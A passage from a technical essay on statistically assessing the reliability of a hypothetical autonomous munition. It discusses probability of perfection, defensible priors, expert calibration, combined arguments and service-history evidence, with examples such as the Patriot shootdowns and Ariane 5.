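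Testing does little, however, to strengthen a belief in perfection. Suppose an assessor gives 90% to perfection, 5% to pfds above one in a thousand, and the other 5% to pfds in between. By the worst-case formula in the 2015 paper by Zhao and colleagues, the probability of perfection rises to 92.9% after 1,000 failure-free demands and to 94.7% after 100,000. It can never go higher, because the worst-case prior puts the in-between 5% at pfds so close to zero that no trial could distinguish them from perfection. Zhao and colleagues consider such a prior unreasonable. If they allow only smooth curves with a single peak, the probability reaches 99.3% after 10,000 demands. But most of that gain comes from the assumed curve, and they do not claim that their starting numbers are realistic. An assessor who wants to rely on perfection therefore needs good grounds for it before the trial begins.

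### Simple enough to be possibly perfect

Zhao and colleagues apply the concept only to software simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning its designers had a fair chance of getting everything right. Bertolino and Strigini describe two situations in which a probability above 90% is plausible. In one, the program does something very simple in a few lines with few branches, and people have checked it with great effort. In the other, the claim covers only certain kinds of failure, and a proof or an equally rigorous check rules them out.

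The two protection systems at the Sizewell B nuclear plant illustrate this distinction. The primary system contained about 100,000 lines of code, and Littlewood and Rushby report that nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was correct. The secondary system was hard-wired and did much less, and they think it might have been possible to claim that it had no design faults.

They also consider it credible that thorough analysis could bring the probability of imperfection down to between one in 100 and one in 10,000, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such figures. Bertolino and Strigini wrote that even moderate trust in perfection is very hard to obtain unless a program is extremely simple. Their caution seems the better guide for weapons, because users and the enemy both create situations the designers did not plan for.

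One part of the example munition meets the condition easily, one meets it with a reservation, and one does not meet it. Suppose the fuze has an interlock that compares two sensor readings with thresholds and lets the warhead arm only after the munition has been launched and has flown a minimum distance. This is very close to Bertolino and Strigini's example of a simple function, a comparison with a yes-or-no output. An assessor might well defend a 99% probability that the interlock will never arm the warhead too early. Such an interlock would protect the crew and the people along the flight path, but even a perfect one would not distinguish between a bus and a tank as the target.

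The geofence check, which serves as the munition's guard, compares an object's coordinates with the boundary of the search area. The program can be short, and reviewers can list the awkward cases, such as an object exactly on the line. But the requirement concerns where the object actually is, and the program has only the position that the navigation system supplies. Littlewood and Rushby include a channel's whole design in the claim of perfection, so a guard with flawless code still fails if a false satellite signal shifts the reported position by a kilometre. An assessor could make the claim conditional on a maximum position error, but would then need separate evidence that the error stays within that limit.

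The claim that the target recogniser never fails is far from justified, because no reviewer can compare its learned numbers with a requirement. Zhao remarks that an assessor would never claim perfection for a complex system treated as a black box. Engineers can read every number in a neural network, but this does not give them the understanding needed to support such a claim.

### The argument against a perfect recogniser

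Complexity shows only that good grounds for believing in perfection are missing. A stronger argument uses what developers usually know about a trained recogniser:

1. Perfect software does not fail on any demand that can arise in its stated use.
2. On held-out images, which developers keep back from training, the recogniser has mistaken some forbidden objects for permitted targets, and similar scenes can arise in use.
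3. Some forbidden objects produce the same image as permitted ones, so further training cannot remove every such error.
4. Nobody can list everything that may appear in a search area, so a clean result on held-out images would not show that no errors remain.
5. The recogniser therefore deserves no probability of perfection.

By definition, a recogniser known to fail on a scene that can occur has a probability of perfection of exactly zero, even if its error rate is low. The open world and the overlap between classes matter when a developer promises a better version. Suppose that 2% of the objects in view look, at long range, equally like a bus and a troop carrier, and that half of them are buses. A recogniser that proposes an attack on all of them has a pfd of at least one in 100, however well its developers trained it, because the image does not contain the information needed to tell them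 apart.

A developer can reply that the recogniser should refuse anything ambiguous. This works for the overlaps that developers know about, though the recogniser will miss some targets. It works less well for objects unlike anything in the training data, because neural networks can be confidently wrong about them. If a cautious recogniser makes no wrongful proposal on 3,000 representative held-out scenes, the result supports a pfd of about one in a thousand, but it doesn't show that the recogniser never fails.

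A better reply is to narrow the stated use. The munition might hunt only one large and distinctive type of mobile radar, in a stretch of closed desert without civilian traffic. The buses that confused the recogniser in the held-out images would then fall outside the range of demands, no forbidden object would resemble the target, and the list of things that could appear might be short. Perfection is then a reasonable hypothesis, but it depends on people staying out of the desert as well as on the software. If the chance that a decision involves a stray civilian vehicle is only one in 10,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one will appear in 10,000 decisions. The recogniser might handle it correctly, but the assessor can no longer leave such vehicles out of the stated use. Narrowing the use still helps a great deal, because it lowers the pfd even where it cannot establish perfection.

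A camera can produce only finitely many different images, so a recogniser that responds safely to all of them must exist, and training might happen to find it. An assessor who gives a recogniser with no known errors a probability of perfection of exactly zero is therefore declining to claim perfection, not proving it absent. This is safe because, as Bertolino and Strigini show, for a given pfd of the faulty program, ignoring the possibility of perfection never makes the predicted chance of survival too high. It only means that the assessor has to do more testing.

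The idea of a share supports the same conclusion. For hand-written software, the urn of alternative programs is a thought experiment, but a developer can run the same training procedure 100 times from different random starting values and get 100 different networks. If each of them makes some wrongful proposal on realistic scenes, there is no reason to expect the next one to be perfect.

### The least certain component

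A function that needs all of its components to work is perfect only if each of them is. Every case in which the whole is perfect is therefore also a case in which the recogniser is perfect, and so

P(whole function perfect) ≤ the smallest of the components' probabilities of perfection.

The munition's probability of perfection (θ) can't exceed that of its least certain component, whether or not the components' faults are independent. Suppose the assessor gives the interlock a 99% probability of perfection, the geofence check 95% and, very generously, the recogniser 5%. Then θ is at most 5%, and if the three are independent it is 4.7%. Even if years of further evidence raised the interlock's figure to 99.99%, the limit would still be 5%. With θ at 5%, the assessor needs 5,886 failure-free demands to show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most one in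 a thousand. Someone who mistakenly used the interlock's 99% for the whole munition would conclude that it needed no trial.

The rule reverses when either of two components is enough to prevent the failure. Zhao notes that such a system is at least as likely to be perfect as its more certain component. The guard provides this kind of protection outside the search area, where an attack requires both the recogniser and the guard to fail. Inside the area, the guard lets every proposal through, so only the recogniser can prevent an attack on a bus.

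The same reasoning applies to low failure rates. The munition's pfd is at least the rate at which the recogniser proposes wrongful attacks inside the search area. An assessor therefore cannot be more confident that the munition's pfd is at most one in 10,000 than that the recogniser's rate is at most one in 10,000. However good the evidence about the fuze and the guard, 90% confidence in that bound for the munition also requires evidence that justifies at least 90% confidence in it for the recogniser.

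### A prior for the recogniser

An assessor can still hold a partial prior about the recogniser, in the form of confidence θ that its pfd is at most some ε above zero for a stated operational profile. The assessor has to choose ε based on the evidence. If the evidence supports only even odds that the pfd is at most one in 2,000, the prior offers no saving over classical testing, because the conservative method needs 5,885 failure-free demands to reach the munition's target, almost twice the 2,995 that classical testing needs.

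The assessor also needs a more detailed prior in case a demand fails. Salako and Muhammad studied the guaranteed minimum chance that a run of future demands will all succeed when the record already contains failures. If the assessor has given probabilities for too few ranges of the pfd, then under the worst prior any failure is a sign that the software almost always fails. With at least three ranges, further successes can raise the guaranteed chance again. For the recogniser, the ranges might be pfds up to one in 10,000, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and above one in 1,000. The assessor has to justify the probability given to each range separately.

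Without some probability that the recogniser is perfect, its chance of avoiding a wrongful attack falls towards zero as it makes more decisions. With a pfd of exactly one in 10,000, it would have a 99% chance of making 100 engagement decisions without a wrongful attack, so a force that planned no more than 100 could call it quasi-perfect. Over 10,000 decisions, that chance falls to 37%.

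## What makes a prior defensible

An assessor's belief about a weapon can be true without being justified. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a soldier who sees Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The soldier is right, but only by luck, because the organisation also helps combatants. An assessor who is 90% confident in the example munition because its manufacturer has a good reputation may be lucky in the same way.

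*Bayesian Reliability* (Wilson and Fronczyk, 2016), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, says that a prior should capture what people know about a system and "be defensible". It advises analysts to check that the earlier information is relevant and to see how much the result changes under other reasonable priors. A prior for a lethal autonomous function needs to meet stricter conditions, because a strong prior can replace most of the trial.

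### The price of a prior

The evidence that raises θ from 0.5 to 0.9 has to substitute for 2,196 failure-free engagement decisions if θ is the munition's probability of perfection, or 2,440 if θ is the confidence that the pfd is at most one in 10,000.

Bayes' rule shows how strong such evidence must be. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the odds from 1 to 1 into 9 to 1, so the evidence must be nine times as likely to appear if the munition is perfect as if it is not. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use the logarithm of this ratio to judge how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one. For the munition, it converts directly into tests:

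demands replaced = ln(ratio) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ 1,000 × ln(ratio).

Suppose an outside team reviews the munition, and such reviews pass 95% of perfect munitions and 50% of imperfect ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.9, so a pass replaces about 640 demands and raises θ from 0.5 to 0.66. To justify 0.9, the review would have to pass no more than about 11% of imperfect munitions. The reviewers can know that rate only if someone later found out which of the munitions they passed had faults. A wounded fighter is about as likely to receive medical help as a wounded civilian, so the soldier's evidence has a ratio close to 1, whose logarithm is close to zero.

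Carmakers would also like to replace expensive trials with other evidence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for shortening the road testing of assisted and automated driving. Every method had gaps or other substantial weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Conditions that an assessor can check

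The evidence for a prior must be separate from the trial results that will update it, or the assessor will count the same successes twice. Suppose an assessor starts at θ = 0.5 and sees 1,472 failure-free demands, which raise the guaranteed confidence to 81%. If the assessor then uses 81% as the prior and enters the same demands again, the result is 95%, which should have taken 2,943 demands. This can easily happen by accident when the engineers who state the prior have already seen the early trials. Drug regulators guard against it by having companies fix the prior in advance. The US FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), tells companies to specify and justify the whole prior in the trial protocol. It adds that companies can sometimes benefit from deciding how to use earlier trials before they know the results of those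 trials.

The evidence must also concern the same failure and conditions of use as the prior. The bomb in Wilson and Fronczyk's worked example passes a test if it detonates. A long record of such tests could support a claim about the munition's fuze, but not about its choice of targets. The FDA lists similar mismatches for drugs, such as different patients, a different measure of success, or data from before a change in standard care. A recogniser's clean record in open desert no longer meets this condition once the force sends the munition into a town.

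A stated probability also needs a reference class or a mechanism behind it. A reference class is a group of similar systems with known outcomes, which gives a proportion such as nine in ten. A mechanism is an account of why the failure cannot happen, or can happen only rarely. Without either, nobody can justify setting θ at 0.9 rather than 0.6. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a guidance document that excludes methods for predicting reliability from development measures, such as the rate at which developers find defects, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

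A reference class can mislead if somebody chose its members after seeing how they turned out. Suppose a manufacturer reports that nine of its ten earlier guards never failed, but leaves out eight that it withdrew after failures. The true share is nine in eighteen. The omission raises θ from 0.5 to 0.9, so the manufacturer needs 2,196 fewer demands. To prevent such selection, the FDA wants companies to set their inclusion criteria before they search for studies, and to consider unfavourable evidence too.

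The prior must be no stronger than the evidence supports. Suppose an older munition made 3,000 engagement decisions without a wrongful attack, and its maker cites this record to justify 90% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most one in 10,000. Under a uniform prior, the record supports only 26% confidence in that bound, though it supports 95% confidence in a bound of one in 1,000. Similarly, a proof that the guard's code matches its specification does not show that the specification is complete.

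The conclusion should also hold for a sceptic who assigns a lower value to θ. After 747 failure-free demands, an assessor with θ = 0.9 has 95% confidence in the munition, while a colleague with θ = 0.7 has 83% and one with θ = 0.5 has 68%. The colleague at 0.7 would reach 95% after 2,097 failure-free demands. But the sceptic needs reasons too, since an unsupported θ of 0.01 would lengthen the trial to 7,536 demands. The FDA's draft suggests sceptical priors in cases such as a new drug whose close relatives have repeatedly failed. A comparable reason for the munition would be that earlier recognisers from the same developer had failed their trials.

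### Informative, uninformative and partial priors

Defence analysts often use an informative prior, a complete distribution built from expert judgement or from earlier and similar systems. Wilson and Fronczyk illustrate this with invented data in which the Small Diameter Bomb II fails to detonate in 2 of 14 tests, after 3 failures in 17 earlier tests. Because the earlier tests were only partly realistic, Wilson and Fronczyk give those 17 the weight of 7. Including them narrows the 95% interval for the bomb's reliability from 0.60–0.96 to 0.67–0.96.

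The weight given to old tests matters far more when the target is a very low pfd. Suppose an older munition made 5,000 engagement decisions without a wrongful attack. At half weight, these count as 2,500 demands, and the new munition needs only 494 more. At one-tenth weight, it needs 2,494. The old record can't show which weight is right, so the weight needs its own justification.

An uninformative prior is meant to express no opinion, but a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another, a difficulty the FDA's draft also mentions. An assessor could treat all pfds from 0 to 1 as equally likely, or could treat all powers of ten alike, so that a pfd between one in 1,000 and one in 100 is as likely as one between one in 100 and one in 10. These priors lead to very different trials, though both sound neutral.

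| Prior for the munition | Belief in the claim before testing | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Informative, old record at half weight | 91.8% | 494 |
| Informative, old record at one-tenth weight | 39.4% | 2,494 |
| Flat over the pfd | 0.1% | 2,994 |
| Flat over powers of ten, from one in a million to 1 | 50% | about 770 |
| Partial, 50% probability of perfection | at least 50% | 2,943 |
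| Partial, 90% probability of perfection | at least 90% | 747 |

Changing the scale on which the prior is flat shortens the trial by more than 2,200 demands, about as much as raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9, and can be done without any evidence. The prior that is flat over powers of ten and the partial prior below it both start with a 50% belief in the claim, but the first needs a trial only about a quarter as long because its curve has a different shape.

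A partial prior is the easiest of the three to defend because it contains the fewest statements. An assessor with good evidence for more statements can add them, and Salako and Muhammad note that the worst-case result then approaches the one a complete prior would give.

### How well experts judge probabilities

When records are scarce, θ has to come from expert judgement. Bishop and colleagues report that experts find it hard to state even one or two points of a prior distribution. Calibration is also a problem. An expert is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims they consider 90% probable turn out to be true.

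For more than a century, even physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their estimates of physical constants such as the speed of light, although rivals reviewed the work and repeated the experiments. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff showed this in a 1986 study of published values, which Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) cite in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. Bloomfield and Littlewood find the result chastening because few software engineers would expect to understand their field as well as physicists understand theirs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly warns that high confidence is probably very hard to reach even in the basic claims of a safety argument for advanced AI, particularly when those claims depend on judgements about future outcomes.

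If an expert is overconfident, and their 90% claims come true only 70% of the time, the assessor should use θ = 0.7 and test the munition on 1,350 more demands. Overconfidence is hard to detect, because someone who is right 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten judgements right. Each judgement about a very low pfd also takes thousands of demands to settle, so few experts will have even ten settled cases. An assessor can test experts on coarser questions, such as whether a component will fail in its first hundred demands, but skill at those may not carry over to much rarer failures.

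### Refusing to give a number

Some engineers would rather not state θ at all, and the US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, gives them some support. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, quotes the standard as saying that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". One reason is that most software is written for a particular application. The standard also sets a "level of rigor" for how deeply developers must analyse and verify a function.

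A numerical estimate can also leave out doubts that a description in words would include. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers were seriously worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

Verbal estimates, however, can be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby also recall that officials interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. More basically, anyone who fields a weapon already acts on some probability, even if they refuse to state one. MIL-STD-882E requires an authorised official to accept the known risks before people are exposed to them, and the assessment rates the probability of each hazard on a scale from "frequent" to "improbable". According to AcqNotes'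 *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, this process also covers autonomous weapons. Suppose that fielding a munition brings a benefit of 1 if it meets its claim and a harm of 9 if it does not. Fielding it makes sense only if the probability that it meets the claim is above 90%, so an official who fields it acts as if the probability were that high.

This reply is right that an official cannot avoid the probability by leaving it unstated. But it gives no reason to believe the implied figure is justified, since the official may have just wanted the weapon. It also yields only a lower limit on that figure, which depends on how the official values the harm. People who think no θ is defensible can consistently refuse to field the munition, or insist on the classical trial of 2,995 demands, which needs no prior. After that trial, the official must still judge whether this particular munition is good enough.

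### Combining several arguments

An assessor will usually have more than one argument for the same belief. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument, and a British defence standard once suggested combining a logical proof with statistical testing. If two arguments are independent, the doubts they leave can be multiplied. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives a combined doubt of 0.5%. But if the analysis removes only doubts that testing had already removed, the combined confidence stays at 95%.

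For a learned recogniser, both arguments may depend on the same data. Suppose one argument for a pfd of at most one in 10,000 comes from the recogniser's training and held-out results, and the other from a separate verification that uses images from the same data set. Let s be the chance that the data set is unrepresentative, which defeats both arguments, and let u be the chance that an argument fails for reasons of its own. If the assessor cautiously treats the belief as false whenever both arguments fail, then

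doubt after one argument = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − u)

doubt after both = s + (1 − s)u².

Throughout the table, the doubt remaining after one argument is 10%, so either argument alone would justify θ = 0.9 and a trial of 830 demands.

| Chance that the shared data set is unrepresentative | θ from both arguments | Failure-free demands still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 0 |
| 2% | 97.3% | 0 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 61 |
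| 8% | 92.0% | 565 |
| 10% | 90.0% | 830 |

If most of the doubt about each argument concerns the data, the second argument adds very little. At 8%, it shortens the trial by 265 demands, but an assessor who treated the two arguments as independent would conclude that the munition needed no trial.

Bloomfield and Littlewood found the same pattern for two statistical arguments that each give 81% confidence alone. Together the arguments give 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that the assumptions behind both are false, 85.5% if the chance is 5%, and only 81% if it is 10%. Bloomfield and Littlewood also doubt that such assumptions are ever independent. If engineers discover that their test conditions were unrealistic, they have reason to suspect that they misunderstood the system in other ways, including when they wrote the specification.

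Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a fuller model in which one argument is a trial without failures and the other is a successful verification of the program against its specification. The trial can mislead if the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each response was correct, is faulty, and the verification can mislead if the specification is wrong. These errors may be linked, because someone who misunderstands the requirement can make the same mistake in both the oracle and the specification.

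In one example, each argument alone leaves 12% doubt that the probability of failure on demand is below one in a thousand, and together they leave 4.5%. That example assumes a 10% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. If their errors were independent, that chance would be 17.5% and the combined doubt would be 6.9%. Another example assumes that the errors are positively correlated, which is more likely. The specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and the chance that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 4% under independence. Verification alone then leaves 12% doubt, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%. Adding verification to testing therefore removes only about a sixth of the doubt that remains after testing.

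A favourable second argument can even lower confidence. In a further example, confidence in the claim is 80% before any evidence, 96.6% after verification alone, and 99.96% after 10,006 failure-free demands alone, but only 96.7% after both. Under the model's assumptions, any program will pass verification against a wrong specification, whereas a program with even a small fault will almost certainly fail against a correct one. Passing therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to 3.9%. A wrong specification makes a faulty oracle more likely, so the failure-free test is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Wright suspect that some of the starting beliefs in this example are unrealistic, and leave open whether real experts' beliefs would ever produce the effect.

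The munition's assessor can weaken such links by having one team write the specification and another judge the trial results against the original requirement. Separate teams will not help if both rely on the same unrepresentative images. If all of the 10% doubt concerns the shared data set, as in the last row of the table, verifying the recogniser on an independently collected set could reduce the number of failure-free demands required by up to 830.

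## Service history of older weapons

Service history is the record of how a product has performed in real use. If a force has used an older munition for years without a known wrongful engagement, it may want to start with some confidence in a successor built from many of the same parts. Civilian engineers make this argument so often that their standards have a name for it, "proven in use", and rules about when it applies.

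### What the standards require

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, normally expects developers to follow design rules against systematic faults, which are faults present in every copy, such as programming errors. A good enough service record can replace those rules. According to *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, a help page from the industrial controls maker Omron, a service record cannot replace the calculation of how often hardware fails at random, or the rules for how a system responds when it detects a fault.

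The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". Users need, at a minimum, a log of hours in use, a history of firmware revisions, records that separate safe failures from dangerous ones, and evidence that the old application is clearly comparable to the new one. They must also show that someone regularly updates and reviews the reliability data.

Aviation has similar rules. DO-178C, the main guidance on airborne software, lets an applicant use service history in place of some of the usual evidence. The applicant must identify every change to the software during the service period and show that the count of flight hours is accurate and complete. For software that acts only on demand, the applicant must count demands instead of flight hours. Any code that was inactive in the old installation must stay inactive in the new one.

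Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) turned this guidance into decision diagrams in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They found that most paths through the diagrams end in rejecting the service history. Certification projects at the time accepted service experience only for hardware whose failure would have minor effects, and did not accept it for software.

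Mutuel and colleagues also proposed a simpler scheme with minimum periods of service, from one flight hour for functions with minor failure effects to a million hours for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. The applicant must also describe the system in some detail. The service periods alone would be weak evidence, because the minimum for functions with "major" failure effects is 100 hours, and 100 hours without failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 33 hours at 95% confidence.

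### From a good record to a prior

For a weapon, the argument from service history runs as follows:

1. The older weapon made a large and known number of engagement decisions in service, with no recorded wrongful engagement.
2. If a wrongful engagement had occurred, somebody would have noticed and recorded it.
3. The new munition makes these decisions with the same software and sensors.
4. It will meet the same situations about as often.
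5. The old record is therefore evidence about the new munition's pfd.

In practice the four premises are doubtful, and the prior has to reflect that doubt. If they were certain, the assessor would need no trial, because 2,995 failure-free decisions in service would support a probability of failure on demand of at most one in a thousand as well as 2,995 in testing would.

Suppose the older munition made 23,024 engagement decisions without a wrongful attack. Under a uniform prior, this record justifies 90% confidence that the older munition's pfd is at most one in 10,000. If the assessor gives the premises an 80% chance of holding, and disregards the record if they fail, then θ for the new munition is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The trial then needs 2,221 failure-free demands, compared with 830 at θ = 0.9. If the premises have a 50% chance of holding, θ is 0.45 and the trial needs 3,493 demands, more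 than the classical trial needs. A longer record would not help much, since θ cannot exceed the probability that the premises hold.

### Counting decisions instead of hours

Weapons spend most of their service lives in storage or on standby. An air-defence battery might stand ready for 10,000 hours and make only 40 decisions about whether to fire. If it did so without a failure, the hours would support a bound of about one failure in 3,300 hours, but the 40 decisions would support a bound of only about 7% on the probability of failure on demand.

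Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a similar mistake with an operating system. A client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours and wants to use the system in a critical product. The client's calculation would treat each run, from start-up to shut-down, as one trial, and everything the system received during the run as a single input. An input that long almost never recurs, so nobody can show that future runs will resemble the recorded ones. Ladkin and Littlewood consider the calculation far more suitable for functions that return to the same starting state after each demand, as many reactor protection systems do.

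The rate of wrongful engagements by the US Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq depends on what counts as a demand. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. They also engaged nine ballistic missiles, so two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were wrongful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated in 2005 that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each observation counts as a demand, the rate falls below one in a million.

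Both figures describe the same month of war. The lower one includes every decision about an object in view, but most of those decisions were probably easy, since many of the aircraft were not flying towards a battery. An assessor using the record to judge a new air-defence weapon would need to know how many of the decisions were difficult.

### Failures missing from the record

Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection, meaning that people have noticed and recorded every failure, including any concealed by another fault. If people record only a fraction d of wrongful engagements, a weapon whose probability of failure on demand is p appears to have a probability of dp. The number of decisions without a recorded failure needed to support a given bound then rises by a factor of about 1/d. For a bound of one in a thousand at 95% confidence, that number is 5,990 if people record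 half of the wrongful engagements and 29,956 if they record a tenth.

Low values of d are plausible for weapons. A munition that hits a civilian truck in enemy territory destroys much of the evidence, and the crew that fired it may report a successful strike on a military vehicle. When a weapon shoots down a friendly aircraft, the error is much harder to overlook because the aircraft's own side knows it is missing.

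A supplier can also benefit commercially from poor records. *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) describes an invented supplier that keeps detailed logs and honestly tells a customer that it needs two or three more years of data. The customer buys instead from a competitor that logs less than half as much but has followed the prescribed development methods. An assessor who accepts a clean record without asking how its owner looked for failures also rewards poor record-keeping.

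Even when a log records a failure, it may omit the type of error. The entry "engagement failure" could mean that the weapon attacked a bus or that it failed to attack a tank. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines this problem for a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly (a false positive) or miss a danger (a false negative). The paper applies conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to logs that distinguish these errors and to logs that do not.

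As long as the monitor has never failed, the result is the same whether or not the log records types of error. After one failure, the difference can be very large. If the assessor can justify a lower limit only for the total failure rate, enough further successes will restore 95% confidence when the log omits the type of error, but no number will when the log records it, because under the worst prior a good monitor never makes that type of error. An assessor who can also justify a lower limit for each type of error can regain 95% confidence, but in one of Salako and Muhammad's examples this takes about ten trillion further classifications, roughly a thousand times as many as in the analysis without error types.

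The same thing can happen with a weapon. Suppose a good munition fails on one decision in 10,000, nearly always by ignoring a target, and makes a wrongful engagement only once in a million. It is then a hundred times as likely to fail in some way as to make a wrongful engagement. If a munition attacked a bus, an assessor who knows only that it failed will greatly underestimate the strength of the evidence against it.

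The example munition's claim concerns only wrongful engagements. Suppose a record of 5,000 decisions contains one failure of unknown type. The assessor is 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand is at most one in 10,000 and certain that it is at least one in a million. The guaranteed confidence in the claim is 99.9% if the weapon ignored a target, but 57% if it attacked a bus. Salako and Muhammad advise assessors to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of error types and use the lowest result, which here is 57%.

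Better logs would solve part of the problem. Salako and Muhammad cite a US trial of connected cars that recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video, so analysts could later separate valid alerts from false and missed ones. But some cases would still be hard to judge. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Similarly, if an operator stops a munition before it strikes, analysts can tell whether the attack would have been wrongful only from the munition's stored images.

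### Old software in a new setting

Ladkin describes a hypothetical supplier of a temperature sensor whose software has run for over half a million hours in 100 installations without a dangerous failure. The supplier then has to replace some of the sensor's secondary chips, and can show that the new chips execute every instruction exactly as the old ones did. The old installations normally ran at about 100°C, and the plants shut down after any spike to 500°C. A new customer's plant reaches such temperatures for a few hours every day.

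Under the conditions in the new plant, the sensor's new chips report errors more often, sometimes four at once. The software has room to store two sets of four simultaneous reports, but a third set overflows its memory and it stops. In the old plants, a restart had always cleared the memory before it overflowed. In the new plant, the sensor fails about every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as its required safety level allows. Conditions in the old and new plants were within the sensor's specification, and an assessor had judged the uses "sufficiently similar", which was all that IEC 61508 required.

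Europe's Ariane 5 rocket failed in this way on its first flight, number 501, in June 1996, breaking up about 40 seconds after launch. The inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's motion, reused software from the successful Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier.

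The software on flight 501 had hardly changed, and the engineers knew how often it had flown, but the premise of comparable use was false. More flights on Ariane 4 would not have revealed the fault, because that rocket's trajectory never produced values large enough to trigger it. Mutuel and colleagues recommend comparing the volume, frequency and range of the data that a product receives in its old and new uses. Comparing the ranges could have exposed the problem before launch.

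The Patriot's earlier combat use was also not comparable to its use in 2003, when the shootdowns occurred. Most of its earlier combat experience came from the 1991 Gulf War, when batteries fired at ballistic missiles. In 2003 they also had to distinguish hostile missiles from thousands of friendly aircraft, and success against ballistic missiles was little evidence that they could. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. British investigators found that the classification criteria were too general and that the battery lacked communications equipment that would have shown it more of the air traffic.

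The Defense Science Board also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and that training exercises had already shown this weakness. A record that included those exercises would have contained evidence of the problem.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the new use must be identical to that in the old use, not just similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The mode never appears in the service record because nobody regards maintenance as normal operation. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail, even though its inputs otherwise match the old ones.

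No munition can meet this condition exactly, because no two wars present the same situations equally often. But if no situation is more than k times as common in the new use as in the old one, the new pfd is at most k times the old pfd. With k = 3, supporting a pfd of one in 1,000 in the new use requires the older weapon to have shown a pfd of at most one in 3,000, which takes 8,986 decisions without a failure at 95% confidence. If the new use includes a situation that never occurred in the old one, k is infinite and the record gives no bound. Ladkin and Littlewood's maintenance mode and the velocities on Ariane 5 are examples.

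Some differences between the old and new settings are hard to anticipate. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Such a dependence in a munition could go unnoticed through years of peacetime service until an enemy jammed the signals at the start of a war.

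### When some conditions are riskier than others

A single probability of failure on demand (pfd) averages over easy and difficult conditions. Suppose the older munition made 2,900 decisions in open desert and 100 in towns, all without a wrongful engagement. The 3,000 decisions support an upper bound of 0.1% on the pfd, but the 100 decisions in towns support a bound of only about 3% there. If half the decisions in the next war are made in towns, an overall pfd of about 1.5% would still be consistent with the record, even if the munition never fails in the desert.

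Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, studied this problem with a hypothetical fleet of five self-driving cars. His model has five driving conditions, each with its own accident rate, and the assessor is uncertain about both the rates and how often each condition occurs. The cars drive 500 miles without an accident. Popov compared this model with two methods that use a single accident rate: ordinary Bayesian inference with a complete prior, and CBI.

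| Claim about accidents per mile | Confidence before driving | Single rate, complete prior | CBI, as Popov calculates it | Five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| At most 2 in 1,000 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 53.6% | 36.1% |
| At most 3 in 1,000 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 76.3% |

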